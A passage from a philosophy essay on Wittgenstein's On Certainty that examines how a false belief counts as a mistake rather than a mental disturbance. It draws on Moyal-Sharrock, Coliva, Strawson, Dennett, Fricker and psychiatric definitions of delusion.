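4. If a basic certainty fails, the means of finding out mistakes fail with it, so nothing could show that the failure was a mistake.

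The opening premise doesn't require that anyone will ever discover the mistake, only that we can say what discovering it would have been like. A historian who guesses what Caesar ate one morning in Gaul may be wrong without anyone ever finding out, but the person who brought the food would have known. By contrast, Wittgenstein asks at §301 how we should even imagine someone discovering that the earth had not existed long before his birth. In a 1949 conversation, which Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard quote from Norman Malcolm's record, he had asked Malcolm what evidence there could be against the earth's having existed that long: "A document?" Anyone who relied on an old document would already be assuming that there was a past for it to come from.

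Wittgenstein gives everyday examples of what people take for granted while they check something. Someone doing a sum trusts that the figures on the paper are not changing by themselves, and trusts their memory throughout (§337). If a blind man asked Wittgenstein whether he had two hands, Wittgenstein would not look to make sure. If he doubted that he had two hands, he says, he would not know why he should trust his eyes (§125).

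The best illustration is Wittgenstein's example at §315 of a boy looking for something in a room. He opens a drawer and doesn't see it there. He closes the drawer, waits, opens it again in case it is there now, and keeps doing this. When an ordinary searcher finds the drawer empty, she learns that she was wrong about where she left the scissors. The boy can't learn this because he doesn't assume that things stay where people put them, so finding the drawer empty gives him no reason to expect it to be empty the next time he looks. Wittgenstein says that the boy has not learned to look for things. It would be odd to say that he is mistaken about where the thing is.

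An obvious objection is that the friend at §71 can be shown to be mistaken. He believes that he has long been living somewhere he has not, and his neighbours can look at the rent book and find out within five minutes that he is wrong.

Discovering that a belief is false is different from discovering that it is a mistake. Wittgenstein says at §155 that in certain circumstances a man cannot make a mistake, but adds in brackets that the man may still say something false. At §425 he says that he cannot be making a mistake about his own name, but that this does not make him infallible about it. So the neighbours can establish that the friend's belief is false, but they have nothing that would show *him* where he went wrong, because a man who is wrong about where he has lived for months has few beliefs he is surer of that could count against that one. This argument supports the weaker correction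 reading of §74, on which a mistaken person knows enough to recognise a correction. The argument applies less strictly to the friend than to the boy, since the friend may still trust his eyes and be able to read a rent book.

### Certainty without grounds

At §194 Wittgenstein distinguishes two kinds of certainty. Subjective certainty is complete conviction, without any doubt. Something is objectively certain when a mistake is not possible, and he asks whether this must mean that logic excludes a mistake. At §270 he lets someone say that compelling grounds make a certainty objective. Moyal-Sharrock argues, in her part of Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard, that grounds can't be enough. A certainty that rested on grounds would be hard to tell from knowledge, and it would be open to mistake, since people can dispute whether the grounds are good. She concludes that the certainty Wittgenstein was looking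 for has no grounds. He says something close to this at §250, where his having two hands is as certain as anything he could offer as evidence for it, so he can't treat the sight of them as evidence.

This is awkward for the grounds test. If a sane woman has no ground for believing that she has two hands, she has no more ground for her belief than a man who sincerely denies having hands has for his. A lack of grounds alone cannot be the sign of a disturbed mind, because our most secure beliefs lack grounds too. A defender of the test can correctly reply that it applies only to false beliefs, but he still has to explain why lacking a ground matters so much in the man's case and not at all in the woman's. The most likely explanation is that her belief agrees with everything else she says and does, from buttoning her coat to complaining of cold fingers, while his conflicts with nearly everything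 else he says and does. If so, this conflict marks his belief as a delusion much more than its lack of a ground does.

### When a false statement puts the speaker's words in doubt

Wittgenstein also reaches this conclusion by considering meaning. If he said he was a woman and explained the error by saying he had not checked, the explanation would not be accepted (§79). He then says that the truth of his statements is the test of his *understanding* of them (§80), and that if he makes certain false statements, it becomes uncertain whether he understands them (§81). The English word "certain" can be misread here, so in *Über Gewißheit / On Certainty* (2025) Hacker inserts "kinds of" after it to make clear that the remark is about a particular sort of false statement.

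Wittgenstein imagines someone who looks at an English pillar-box and says "I am sure that it's red" (§526). The sentence is true, but the hedge is so odd that we should suppose he was colour-blind, or that he had a poor command of English and knew the colour's name in another language. If neither was the case, Wittgenstein says, we should not quite understand him. A speaker who flatly called the pillar-box green in good light would raise the same suspicions. We test whether people know what "red" means by seeing whether they apply it to red things, so anyone who misnames the colour of the plainest samples fails the test.

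Davidson's argument about interpretation supports a similar conclusion, since he holds that too many errors about a thing make it unclear what the speaker's beliefs are about. But the argument from meaning may rule out false beliefs as well as mistakes. If we are unsure whether a man understands the words "I have no hands", we are equally unsure whether he believes that he has no hands, so we can't say that he has a false belief. The argument also does little to explain why the friend who has got his address wrong isn't making a mistake, since his neighbours are worried because they understand him.

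Wittgenstein turns from words to judgement at §§155–156. He writes that if Moore were to assert the opposite of the things he declares certain, we should not merely disagree with him but "regard him as demented". To make a mistake, a man must already judge in conformity with mankind. He can still disagree with others on particular points, as anyone who makes a mistake does, but we can recognise his mistake only because he otherwise judges much as we do. When a chess player moves her bishop to the wrong square, we can say whether the move is bad or illegal because the rest of her play is recognisably chess. If she stirred her coffee with the bishop, we would not look for a rule she had misapplied, because she would not be making a chess move at all.

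Wittgenstein is not sure that "demented" is always the right word either. At §217 he considers someone who supposes that all our calculations are uncertain, on the grounds that mistakes are always possible. He writes that perhaps we would call this person crazy, but asks whether we can say the person is in error or just reacts differently.

### Mistakes that a practice provides for

Near the end of the notes (§647), Wittgenstein distinguishes a mistake for which "a place is prepared in the game" from a complete irregularity that happens as an exception. He gives no example there, but an earlier remark about a train can serve as one (§444). A person can say that the train leaves at two o'clock and add "Check it once more to make certain", or that he has just looked it up in a new timetable. Everyone understands these additions because everyone knows how people come to be wrong about trains.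 Wittgenstein then asks what he could add to "I have two hands" to show that it was reliable, and answers that at most he could say the circumstances were ordinary (§445).

Most practices have a place for error in this sense. Shops give receipts so that customers can query the bill, and newspapers print corrections. These arrangements work only if the errors are of familiar kinds and irregularities are uncommon. Wittgenstein says that if people often came to think they had not been competent to judge, the character of the language-game would change completely (§§645–646).

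This accounts for small groundless errors better than the grounds test does. The nurse who thinks on Wednesday that it is Tuesday has no real ground for her belief, and neither did Marta for her belief about her sister's flight time. But calendars, rotas and departure boards exist partly because people lose track of days and mix up times. By the standard of §647, both women are mistaken, whether or not they had grounds.

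When someone seems to be wrong where no place is prepared, people look for another explanation. Wittgenstein mentions a good many:

- **A joke.** A child reports that some adult claims to have been on the moon, and Wittgenstein tells him that the man was joking (§106).
- **A lie.** If he says that he has just had lunch, his listener may think he is lying (§659).
- **The wrong word.** He once told a companion, in English, that a branch had the typical shape of an elm's. When they later passed some ash trees he said that these were the branches he had meant. The companion pointed out that they were ashes, and he replied that he had always meant ash when he said elm (§649).
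- **Momentary confusion.** If he denied that twelve twelves are 144, he might say afterwards that he had been confused, but not that he had been making a mistake (§304).
- **A drug.** If a drug has taken away his consciousness, he is not really talking and thinking (§676).
- **Madness.** Someone who flew from America to England a few days ago can think otherwise only if he is mad (§674).

The joker and the liar never held the supposed false belief. The man who said "elm" had a true belief and used the wrong word for it. Wittgenstein compares the drugged man to a sleeper who says "it is raining" while it happens to be raining outside, and who is no more right for that. On this view, the drugged man has no opinion to be wrong about. When a false belief persists, momentary confusion can't explain it, and madness is the only remaining explanation on which the person sincerely holds the belief.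 This may be why Wittgenstein describes the friend's case at §71 as a "mental disturbance". He stipulates that the friend really does imagine having lived elsewhere, which rules out the milder explanations.

### What kind of thing is a basic certainty?

Philosophers who follow Wittgenstein disagree about what basic certainties are, and their answers have different consequences for error. In *The Animal in Epistemology*, Moyal-Sharrock holds that they are unreflective ways of acting, which look like propositions only when somebody puts them into words. They then express rules of grammar, which in Wittgenstein's wide use of the term are conditions for making sense. A rule is neither true nor false, so there is nothing in it to be mistaken about. Moyal-Sharrock says that if she came to believe her biological parents were lions, others would investigate her English or, "more sadly", her sanity.

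She counts "For months I have lived at address A" among the basic certainties, but if that is neither true nor false, it is hard to see how the friend can have a false belief about it. She replies that one sentence can be used in two ways. Suppose someone asks her to keep still in the next room while he switches on an alarm, and she shouts back "I am not moving". For her this expresses a certainty, but for him it is information that might be false. By the same reasoning, the friend's neighbours can treat his address as a matter of fact. But the friend seems to disagree with them about that fact, and her account leaves it unclear whether he does.

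Duncan Pritchard thinks that basic certainties are commitments to particular propositions, that they do not come from reasoning, and that we properly stop giving reasons when we reach them. It seems to follow that such a commitment could be false, but it would not then be an error of *reasoning*, because no reasoning led to it. Of these views, his is the closest to the grounds test.

Annalisa Coliva calls basic certainties "Janus-faced" because a sentence such as "Here is my hand" is both a judgement, which can be true or false, and a rule for making other judgements. While it serves as a rule, people presumably will not let anything count as showing that it is false. Moyal-Sharrock objects, in Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard, that a sentence can't do both jobs at once for the same person, just as nobody can use a yardstick to measure a table while measuring the yardstick. The objection is fair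 for "Here is my hand", but Coliva's view suits a man's belief about his own address rather well. His address is a fact that others can look up, and he also relies on it whenever he walks home.

Crispin Wright also says that we hold some propositions with dogmatic confidence because they function "as in effect rules", so on his view too a person who denied one could be saying something false. At a conference in 2003, Moyal-Sharrock asked him what he had done with the animal in *On Certainty*, and he answered that there is no animal in epistemology. Yet he also warns that in ordinary thought we surround even basic judgements with "a rhetoric of reasons". If so, people will offer reasons for a basic judgement when asked, even though no reasons led them to it, so offering one does not show that they had a ground.

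Michael Williams takes basic certainties to be knowledge, and on his conception of knowledge nobody can be wrong about what he knows. On this view, the friend never knew where he lived and only thought he did. But Marta would also say "I thought I knew" about her train, so Williams's view helps less than the others to explain why the friend's failure is not a mistake. It also fits badly with Wittgenstein's refusal at §425 to call himself infallible.

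The text seems to favour the view that basic certainties can be false. Wittgenstein speaks of a "false belief of this sort" at §72. Moyal-Sharrock could answer that this is an early remark, since she thinks he realised only gradually that basic certainties are not propositions, and she locates this realisation at §204. But in the last days of his life he still wrote, at §663, that he has a right to say "I can't be making a mistake about this" even if he is in error.

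### The moon

In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein often returns to his certainty that he had never been on the moon, and he often supports it by saying that nobody had. At §108 he says that "our whole system of physics forbids us to believe it", and asks how the traveller overcame gravity and lived without an atmosphere. At §286 he imagines people who believe that such journeys sometimes happen, and says that they are wrong and we know it. He wrote these remarks in 1950. Apollo 11 landed on the moon on 20 July 1969, the year the book was published. If so firm a certainty could become false within twenty years, perhaps "inconceivable" only ever means that nobody has yet worked out how to do it.

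Wittgenstein was making three claims. The first, that he had never been on the moon, was true. The second, that nobody else had been there, was true when he wrote it. The third, that nobody *could* get there, was wrong, as the Apollo engineers showed. The trip had always been physically possible, since under Newton's mechanics a body can leave the earth if it goes fast enough.

The belief that reaching the moon was impossible looks like an ordinary mistake. People in 1950 knew that gravity is strong, that there is no air in space and that no machine had ever made the trip, and they inferred more than these facts supported. Their belief had grounds, and it fitted what they rightly knew. But this creates a problem for the argument, because if the impossibility of reaching the moon was a basic certainty, then a basic certainty turned out to be a mistake.

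Moyal-Sharrock replies, in Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard, that it was a *local* certainty, part of a community's outlook at a certain time. On her view, the landing made it obsolete rather than falsifying it, as when people cancel a rule of a game because it no longer serves a purpose. This is plausible for "nobody has been on the moon" but much less so for "it isn't possible to get there". Club members who followed a rule before the club cancelled it were not wrong, but a father who told his daughter in 1950 that a moon landing was impossible was wrong, as the 1969 landing showed.

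It is simpler to say that Wittgenstein put this belief in the wrong class. His own picture allows for that, since he compares what people take for granted to the bed and banks of a river, made partly of hard rock and partly of sand that the water shifts (§§96–99). A drawback of this view is that people can't always tell which kind of belief they are relying on. But his questions at §108 help in deciding whom to listen to. He says that we would feel intellectually very distant from someone who replied that nobody knows how one gets to the moon, but that those who get there know at once that they are there. A rocket engineer in 1950, by contrast, could have begun to answer the question about gravity.

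Wittgenstein's certainty that he had never been on the moon did not depend on the trip being impossible. Hacker reports that one manuscript variant replaces the moon with the north pole, which explorers had reached long before 1950. At §269 Wittgenstein is just as sure that he has never been in Bulgaria, since he has never been anywhere near the Balkans. If a teacher in Leeds sincerely said today that she had walked on the moon last spring, her colleagues would not think she had made a mistake, even though they know that astronauts have walked there.

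### "Cannot" and "can hardly"

Wittgenstein himself raises the other serious difficulty. At §673, written two days before he died, he suggests that it is hard to distinguish cases in which he *cannot* be mistaken from those in which he can *hardly* be, and that not every case clearly belongs to one kind. He can list typical cases in which he rightly says that he can't be mistaken, but he finds no feature common to them (§674). He even wonders whether "I can't be making a mistake" is a kind of exaggeration that people use to persuade each other (§669). If nobody can tell the two apart, "cannot" may be only a very emphatic "can hardly", which would contradict his denial at §54 that the difference is one of degree.

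The reply that a distinction can survive a blurred boundary is not enough, because the distinction may still be one of degree. Midnight and noon, for example, differ in the amount of light, although no sharp line divides day from night.

A better reply starts from what people do when they meet contrary evidence. A man says he can hardly have left the iron on, because he remembers switching it off. If he goes home and finds it hot, he admits he was wrong. But if the register at his daughter's school gives his name as Peter, and he has answered to Paul all his life, he tells the school to correct the register. He does this without working out that a clerical error is more probable than an error about his own name. Wittgenstein says that in such cases one piece of evidence conflicts with another, and people must decide which to reject (§641). He also asks why, when someone seems to find an error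 in a calculation that others have checked repeatedly, we should not suspect that the finding is wrong (§650).

This is a real difference of kind, but the same sentence can fall on either side of it depending on the circumstances. At §659 Wittgenstein says that if he tells someone he has just had lunch, the listener may think he is lying or has momentarily lost his wits, but won't think he is mistaken. He then objects, "But that isn't true," because he might have fallen asleep right after the meal without knowing it, slept for an hour, and woken up believing he had just eaten. A man who has flown across the ocean can't normally be mistaken about how he travelled, but he could be if somebody had packed him up in a box (§671). And the tenant whose landlord gave her the wrong house number was mistaken about her own address for months.

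With some ingenuity, one can invent a story like this for many of Wittgenstein's examples. The most he can claim is that a mistake is impossible in *normal* circumstances, which he says we recognise but cannot precisely describe (§27). This claim is not empty, because people can name abnormal circumstances such as sleep, sealed boxes and careless landlords, and ask about them, before any mistake comes to light. In each of these stories the person also had grounds for the false belief, such as the sleeper's memory of his meal or the landlord's word to the tenant. Neighbours who ask how a man could have got his own address wrong are hoping for a story of this kind, but sometimes there isn't one.

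## Does the difference lie in the belief or in those who judge it?

Neighbours who find no such story still have to decide how to treat the man. At §73 Wittgenstein asks how *treating* something as a mistake differs from treating it as a mental disturbance. His German verb is *behandeln*, which, like "treat", can mean either dealing with something in a certain way or giving medical care. He also uses it at §39, where people treat a calculation as absolutely reliable in certain circumstances. At §49 he adds that even when a calculation is fixed for him, this is only a decision for a practical purpose.

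If treating a belief as a disturbance were also only a practical decision, the only thing wrong with the friend at §71 might be that other people had stopped arguing with him. The grounds test would then be misdirected, since it is applied to the believer. Judges could make the difference through the standards they apply, which may not be the believer's own, or through their attitude to him.

### When is a ritual an error?

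In June 1931 Wittgenstein began writing notes on *The Golden Bough*, James Frazer's long comparative study of magic and religion. Frazer thought magic was a false science. On his account, for example, some peoples killed their king in his prime because they believed his soul would otherwise not stay fresh. A footnote in Stephan Palmié's translation of the notes, published with his essay *Translation Is Not Explanation* (2018), quotes Frazer's plea for leniency towards such people. Frazer wrote that their errors were not "the ravings of insanity" but hypotheses that were justifiable when first proposed. He was considering much the same two descriptions as Wittgenstein does at §73, and he chose "mistake" as the fairer one.

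Wittgenstein thought that neither description fitted. He asks whether Augustine was mistaken when he called on God on every page of the *Confessions*, and if not, whether a Buddhist saint with quite different notions was. He answers that neither was in error except where he put forward a theory. A man who kisses a picture of the woman he loves doesn't expect the kiss to affect her. Frazer describes an adoption ceremony in which a woman pulls a boy through her clothes, and Wittgenstein says it is crazy to think that she is in error and believes she gave birth to him. The German word for "error" is *Irrtum*, as at §74, but here Wittgenstein is calling the observer's belief crazy.

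Wittgenstein supports this with evidence an observer could check. The man who stabs an image of his enemy, apparently to kill the enemy, also builds a real hut out of wood and carves his arrows with skill, so he presumably knows how to bring about an effect when he wants one. Wittgenstein also says that when a practice depends on an error, pointing out the error is enough to make a person give the practice up. A people does not give up its religious practices this way, so he concludes that these practices involve no error.

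That conclusion does not follow. A person may keep up a practice after losing an argument because he never meant the practice as a theory, but he may also be stubborn or distrust whoever is arguing with him. The friend in §71 also keeps his belief when the neighbours correct him, yet nobody would say he was performing a ceremony. He is telling people where he has been living, and he might well act on that belief by taking the wrong bus home.

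Some practices also seem to be both ceremony and forecast. Frazer says that people are slow to discover the error in rain magic because rain always comes sooner or later. Wittgenstein finds it strange that they would not have noticed that it comes anyway. But a farmer who dances for rain with his village and also sows two weeks early because of the dance has made a prediction and can be wrong. Wittgenstein leaves some room for this, since he distinguishes magic from procedures that rest on an oversimplified idea of how things work, such as drawing off an illness as if it were a liquid.

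An observer who takes words out of the activity they belong to can see an error where there is none. Lima (2026), in *Religion, Meaning, and the Limits of Explanation*, reads Wittgenstein's notes on Frazer as resisting the assumption that one can analyse language-games apart from cultural practices. So before applying any standard, the judge has to find out whether the person is putting forward an opinion at all.

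### Blunders in a particular system

Wittgenstein returned to the subject in 1938, in lectures on religious belief at Cambridge. Three students took the notes that survive. Kusch (2011) warns in *Disagreement and Picture in Wittgenstein's 'Lectures on Religious Belief'* that many sentences in the notes are incomplete and that it is sometimes unclear whether a passage gives Wittgenstein's view or a student's. According to the notes, Wittgenstein said that a blunder is always "a blunder in a particular system", just as something may be a blunder in one game and not in another.

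Wittgenstein discusses a man who dreams of the Last Judgement and says he now knows what it will be like. If we judge the dream as we would evidence for tomorrow's weather, it is no evidence at all, and it is hard to believe anyone could soberly argue from it. "For a blunder, that's too big," Wittgenstein says. He compares the dreamer to someone who writes numbers on a blackboard, announces that he is going to add, and says that 2 and 21 make 13. In some cases we would say this man was mad or making fun of us, and in others we would look for an entirely different interpretation of what he was doing.

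What counts as a blunder depends on the system a person is working in, so an error that looks too big to be a mistake may show that the judge has picked the wrong system. But the judge can't excuse every error by imagining a system in which it would be correct, because which system a person is working in is a fact about that person. There is surely some code in which 2 and 21 make 13, but the man at the blackboard is right only if he is using it.

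In the lectures, Wittgenstein illustrates the gap between systems with two examples. If someone says that there is a German aeroplane overhead and Wittgenstein replies "Possibly, I'm not so sure", he and the speaker are fairly close. If someone says that he believes in a Last Judgement and Wittgenstein gives the same reply, there is an enormous gulf between them. Kusch explains this by distinguishing two ways of believing. People hold ordinary beliefs as opinions or hypotheses, which evidence can support or undermine, but they hold religious beliefs as faith, which guides a whole life and can't be ranked by how well evidence supports it.

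Outsiders can still criticise believers by the rules of the believers' own religion, or by demands that everyone shares, such as the demand not to deceive oneself. Wittgenstein made the second kind of criticism of a Father O'Hara, who treated religious belief as a question of science. His complaint was that O'Hara was "cheating himself", not that the evidence was insufficient. Kusch thinks the only unavailable criticism is one that uses standards both sides accept to argue against having religious faith at all.

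Martin (2001), in *Wittgenstein's Lectures on Religious Belief*, objects that this picture fits only a small class of believers. The First Vatican Council declared in 1870 that natural reason can prove God's existence and that miracles can prove the Christian religion. Many Protestant fundamentalists also rely on what they take to be evidence, and Martin has seen fairly sophisticated people give up Christianity when they learned of evidence that was new to them. These people hold their beliefs as something like hypotheses. This is a good objection to a general description of religion, but it doesn't refute the point about blunders. If a believer offers her belief as a conclusion from evidence, she can make a mistake by her own standards, whatever Wittgenstein thought of her for treating it that way.

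### The king and the oracle

In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein applies the thought to plain matters of fact. At §92 he imagines a king brought up to believe that the world began with him, and asks whether the king, having always heard this, would have any good reason to doubt it. Moore might convert the king if they met, but it would be "a conversion of a special kind", in which the king came to look at the world differently. Wittgenstein adds that people are sometimes convinced of a view by its simplicity or symmetry.

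Moore would have trouble *proving* his case because the king would not accept his evidence as evidence. Suppose he produces a fossil. Coliva, in *Wittgenstein and Social Epistemology*, points out that fossils bear on the age of the earth only for people who already take for granted that it has existed for a very long time. If the earth had come into existence recently with everything on it, the fossils would still be there. She stresses that people acquire such basic certainties by growing up in a community, not by solitary inquiry. The king acquired his the same way Moore did.

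By the grounds test, the king has made a mistake, because everyone he trusts has told him that the world began with him. This ground fits what he rightly knows, for example that his tutors were right about the rivers and the harvest. But he may be unable to recognise a correction, so on the correction reading of §74 it is doubtful whether he has made a mistake. Marta's mix-up over the flight gets the opposite results from the two halves of §74, because she had no ground but could easily correct herself.

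A clerk might decide, against everything she has learned, that the world began when she was born. Her belief would be of the same kind as the king's and just as false, but hardly anyone would call it a mistake. Moore could judge both by the same standards and still notice the difference, which lies in how each came by the belief and what else each believes. So at least here, the difference does not come from the judge's standards.

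In the harder case, at §§609–612, Wittgenstein imagines people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. He asks whether they are wrong to be guided by it. If we call this wrong, he asks, "aren't we using our language-game as a base from which to combat theirs?" He says he would still give the other man reasons, but that when reasons run out, persuasion follows, as when missionaries convert people.

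People who consult a real oracle can make mistakes too. E. E. Evans-Pritchard, in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), describes how the Azande of central Africa put questions to an oracle by giving poison to a fowl and seeing whether it died. They then confirmed the answer with a second fowl, which had to survive if the first had died. When the two results conflicted, they considered the verdict invalid and might blame bad poison or a broken taboo. In Wittgenstein's phrase from §647, this game had a place prepared for mistakes. A man who put his question badly, or stopped after one fowl, had made a mistake by his neighbours' standards. We may think that everyone who relied on the poison was wrong about what it could reveal, but they had learned to rely on it from people they had good reason to trust.

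In §611 of *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein says that where two principles really can't be reconciled, each man declares the other "a fool and heretic". He doesn't say that each declares the other mad. People argue with fools and condemn heretics, but they don't usually treat them as ill.

### When other people share the belief

Psychiatrists deal with disagreements like this by exempting shared beliefs from the definition of delusion. The DSM glossary excludes a belief that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, and gives an article of religious faith as an example. Without this clause, a doctor who thinks the dead never speak to the living might diagnose a widow as delusional for believing they do, even if her whole village shares the belief.

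One worry is that the clause makes sanity depend on how many people share a belief. *Is there a Problem of Demarcation for Hinges?* raises this worry against Wittgenstein. It cites §281 and attributes to him the view that a basic certainty is pathological if and only if it conflicts with those of the person's community. The paper argues that this would be a bad criterion because every world-changing discovery would have counted as pathological at first. It mentions the reception of Georges Lemaître, the priest and physicist who proposed what we now call the Big Bang. Some of his contemporaries suspected him of letting his religion override his judgment.

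The paper reads a good deal into §281. Wittgenstein says he is sure his friend has no sawdust in his head, and that doubting it would seem to him madness. He adds that other people think the same, but says that *he* agrees with *them*. He does not claim that their agreement makes the doubt mad. The objection also doesn't apply to the DSM clause, which says that a shared belief is not a delusion but does not say that an unshared one is. Lemaître was nearly alone for a time, but he had equations and was willing to discuss them. The objection has more force against the ICD-11 wording quoted earlier, which treats being alone in a belief as an alternative criterion to being wrong.

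The clause has a more serious difficulty in the other direction, because a person might stop counting as deluded merely by finding others who share the belief, which is implausible. *'Mind Control' Experiences on the Internet* (Bell, Maiden and colleagues, 2006) studied a sample of websites on which people reported that others were controlling their minds. Psychiatrists judged that the accounts reflected delusions, but the links between the sites suggested that the writers belonged to a community organised around these beliefs. If such a community counts as a subculture, the clause implies that none of its members is deluded in holding them.

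The clause makes more sense as a guide to where a belief came from. If everyone around the widow says that the dead speak, she probably learned it as she learned most things, from people she trusted. The man on the website believed that someone was controlling his mind before he met anyone who agreed with him, so the community's agreement can't explain how he came to believe it. On this view, the number of people who share a belief is evidence of its origin, but it can mislead. A woman who lives among people who believe in possession may come to believe that she is possessed, while her own family says that she is ill and that possession looks quite different. They accept the general belief and still see that she did not acquire hers in the usual way.

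### Reasoning with someone and managing him

Even a judge who shares all of a person's standards can take different attitudes to him. The philosopher P. F. Strawson described two of them in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). In his example, if someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I will not resent it in the same way. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are *participant* attitudes, which people take to those they deal with as fellow human beings. Someone who takes the *objective* attitude sees another person as someone to manage, cure or train. Strawson says that you can fight someone you see this way, and even negotiate with him, but you can at most pretend to reason with him.

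Strawson writes about responsibility for actions, but his account of excuses extends naturally to beliefs. When we accept the plea "He didn't know", we drop our resentment of one act but go on treating the man as before, and we might do the same for a man who has misread a timetable. When we accept "He wasn't himself", we suspend our ordinary attitudes for a while, which fits the case of the friend whose disturbance may be temporary. We suspend them for longer when the agent is a small child or is severely mentally ill.

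The difference in how we respond to the believer answers the second half of §73 fairly well. If we treat a false belief as a mistake, we offer the believer reasons and expect him to respond to them, whereas if we treat it as a disturbance, we ask what will make him better. For example, a daughter might tell her confused father that the bank has already closed because she wants to stop him walking into town for the third time. She is no longer arguing with him about whether he has money there.

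But the attitude can't be the whole difference. Strawson notes that we sometimes take the objective attitude to normal people, as a refuge from the strains of involvement or out of curiosity. A housing officer at the end of a long day may nod at a tenant's complaint about damp while he works out how to get her out of the room. Managing her this way doesn't disturb her mind, and if the damp is real, he was wrong to take that attitude. Anyone who says that an attitude is out of place must point to something about the other person that makes it so. Strawson says that we ordinarily take the objective attitude because we see someone as incapacitated in some way for ordinary relationships.

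Dennett makes a similar division between ways of explaining and predicting behaviour, which he illustrates in "Intentional Systems" (1971) with a chess-playing computer. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* predicts the computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and will choose the best move available. Someone who takes the *design stance* relies on how its programmers designed it to work. Someone who takes the *physical stance* calculates the move from the physical state of the computer's parts, which is too laborious to be practical unless something has broken.

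We nearly always take the intentional stance toward people. When a prediction fails, Dennett says, we first suppose that the person didn't hear, doesn't know English, or wants something different from what we thought. We give up on the person's rationality only in extreme cases, and then fall back on something like the design stance, where we learn how the person tends to respond and work around it. Dennett says people sometimes take this attitude to the insane.

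Dennett also says why false beliefs need more explanation than true ones. If a woman facing a bus in good light believes that it is a tram, we need a story about why she believes this, but we would not need one if she believed that it was a bus. In "True Believers" (1981) he says that a false belief requires a special history, and that most of this history will consist of true beliefs. The tenant with the wrong house number had such a history, since she rightly believed that her landlord had told her the number, that landlords know their own houses, and that her letters were arriving. This is close to the suggestion at §74. When people can't find such a history for the friend, they start to ask whether he has a fever or has hit his head, and so move towards explaining his belief by design or physics.

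They make this move only when explaining where the belief came from. Once they know that he thinks he lives across town, they can predict that he will look for his bus at the wrong stop. Likewise, a man who is sure that his sister has poisoned the cake will not eat it. With people in such states, it is often easy to understand how a belief leads to what they do but impossible to understand why they have it. So neither stance has to apply to the whole person, and a doctor may sensibly take both within one conversation.

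Dennett says we are free to decide whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it would work if we did is an objective matter, so taking the stance does not make it succeed. This is true of the cake as well as the chess computer.

### Where everyday explanations run out

Dominic Murphy argues in *The Folk Epistemology of Delusions* (2012) that we may call a belief delusional when we can't explain it in any everyday psychological terms. Similar ideas appeared earlier. Karl Jaspers held that some delusions are beyond understanding, and judges in disputes over wills have asked whether they can understand how someone came to hold a belief.

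Murphy's proposal is more generous than the grounds test because people ordinarily explain beliefs by wishes, flattery, prejudice and tiredness as well as by reasons. The mother who can't bear to think that her son is a thief may have no ground for believing him innocent, but everyone understands why she does. By Murphy's standard, neither she nor the nurse who thinks it is Tuesday is deluded. The proposal therefore makes room for beliefs that had no place in §74.

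His thesis also explains the cultural clause without appealing to how many people share the belief. Growing up among people who believe something is one of the most familiar ways of coming to believe it. We can explain the king's belief about the age of the world in a sentence, but we can't do this for the clerk in Leeds.

It matters, though, who must be unable to explain the belief. A young doctor who has never met anyone from a patient's village may be unable to explain a belief that the patient's cousin could explain at once. If the doctor's failure is enough to make the belief a delusion, whether the patient is deluded depends on which doctor she sees. The natural solution is to require that even a well-informed listener who took the time to understand her would be unable to explain the belief. But then the actual listener's failure is only evidence that there is no explanation, and the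 thesis makes delusion depend much less on the judge than it seemed to.

Many families know that an infection can make an elderly person suddenly confused, so that she believes there are strangers in the attic. They can explain the belief, and if it has happened before in their house, the explanation is an everyday one. They still don't think that their grandmother has made a mistake. Murphy could reply that this is a medical explanation that happens to be widely known, and that he means explanations in terms of what people notice, want, feel and hear from others. I think he would be right, but then the distinction is between two kinds of explanation rather than between what the neighbours can and can't explain.

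### When the listener is at fault

A hearer may also fail to understand a speaker because he isn't listening. Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), describes two ways of wronging someone as a source of knowledge. In *testimonial injustice*, a hearer believes a speaker less than he should because of a prejudice about people like her. In *hermeneutical injustice*, a person can't make sense of an experience, or can't get others to, because her society has no adequate way of talking about it. Coliva lists several philosophers who have applied *On Certainty* to such injustices.

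Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017), in *Epistemic Injustice in Psychiatry*, argue that people with mental disorders are even more exposed to such treatment than people with bodily illnesses, partly because of stereotypes about them. A doctor who expects a patient to make no sense may stop asking questions before he hears the answer that would have explained the belief. He will then sincerely report that he could not understand it, and if Murphy's standard were applied carelessly, his report would confirm the diagnosis.

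Such a doctor may also let one false belief discredit all of a patient's other beliefs. Wittgenstein thought in §69 that other people would not do this to him, but some people do. A patient who wrongly believes that the radio is talking about her may be right that the new tablets make her dizzy.

In 1972, Martha Mitchell, whose husband was running President Nixon's re-election campaign, told reporters that a guard had held her in a hotel room to stop her talking about the campaign. Nixon's aides spread the story that she was drinking and unwell. The Watergate investigations later confirmed much of what she had said, and the psychologist Brendan Maher used the term "Martha Mitchell effect" for the error of diagnosing a delusion in someone who is describing real events. The truth of her story would not be enough to show that she wasn't deluded, since a delusion can be true. But she believed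 that she had been held in a room because it had happened to her, and she could say where and when.

Wittgenstein feared something like this for himself. In 1947 he told Maurice O'Connor Drury, a former pupil who had become a psychiatrist, "You must always be puzzled by mental illness." He said that if he became mentally ill, he would most dread Drury taking a common-sense attitude and taking it for granted that he was deluded. Drury's record is our only source for the remark. It fits uneasily with §71, where Wittgenstein is quick to call his friend's belief a mental disturbance, though in that example he stipulates what the friend imagines, while a doctor has to find out what a patient imagines. He did not tell Drury that nobody is ever deluded, or that the difference lies entirely in the doctor's attitude, which would have left Drury with nothing to be puzzled about.

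### What would the believer do with a reason?

Much of this points to the same reply, that a person's responsiveness to grounds is a fact about her and does not depend on how anyone treats her. She is responsive if she would give up a belief, or at least hold it less firmly, when she loses her reasons for it or encounters good reasons against it.

Imagine a sailor alone on an island who cuts a notch in a tree for each day but misses four days during a fever. His almanac predicts an eclipse on the fourteenth, and it arrives on what he thinks is the tenth. He realizes that he must have missed four days and cuts four more notches. A second sailor, on another island, miscounts in the same way but decides that somebody has tampered with the moon. Neither man has anyone there to argue with him or call a doctor, yet they still differ in the way that Wittgenstein's two words seem to mark.

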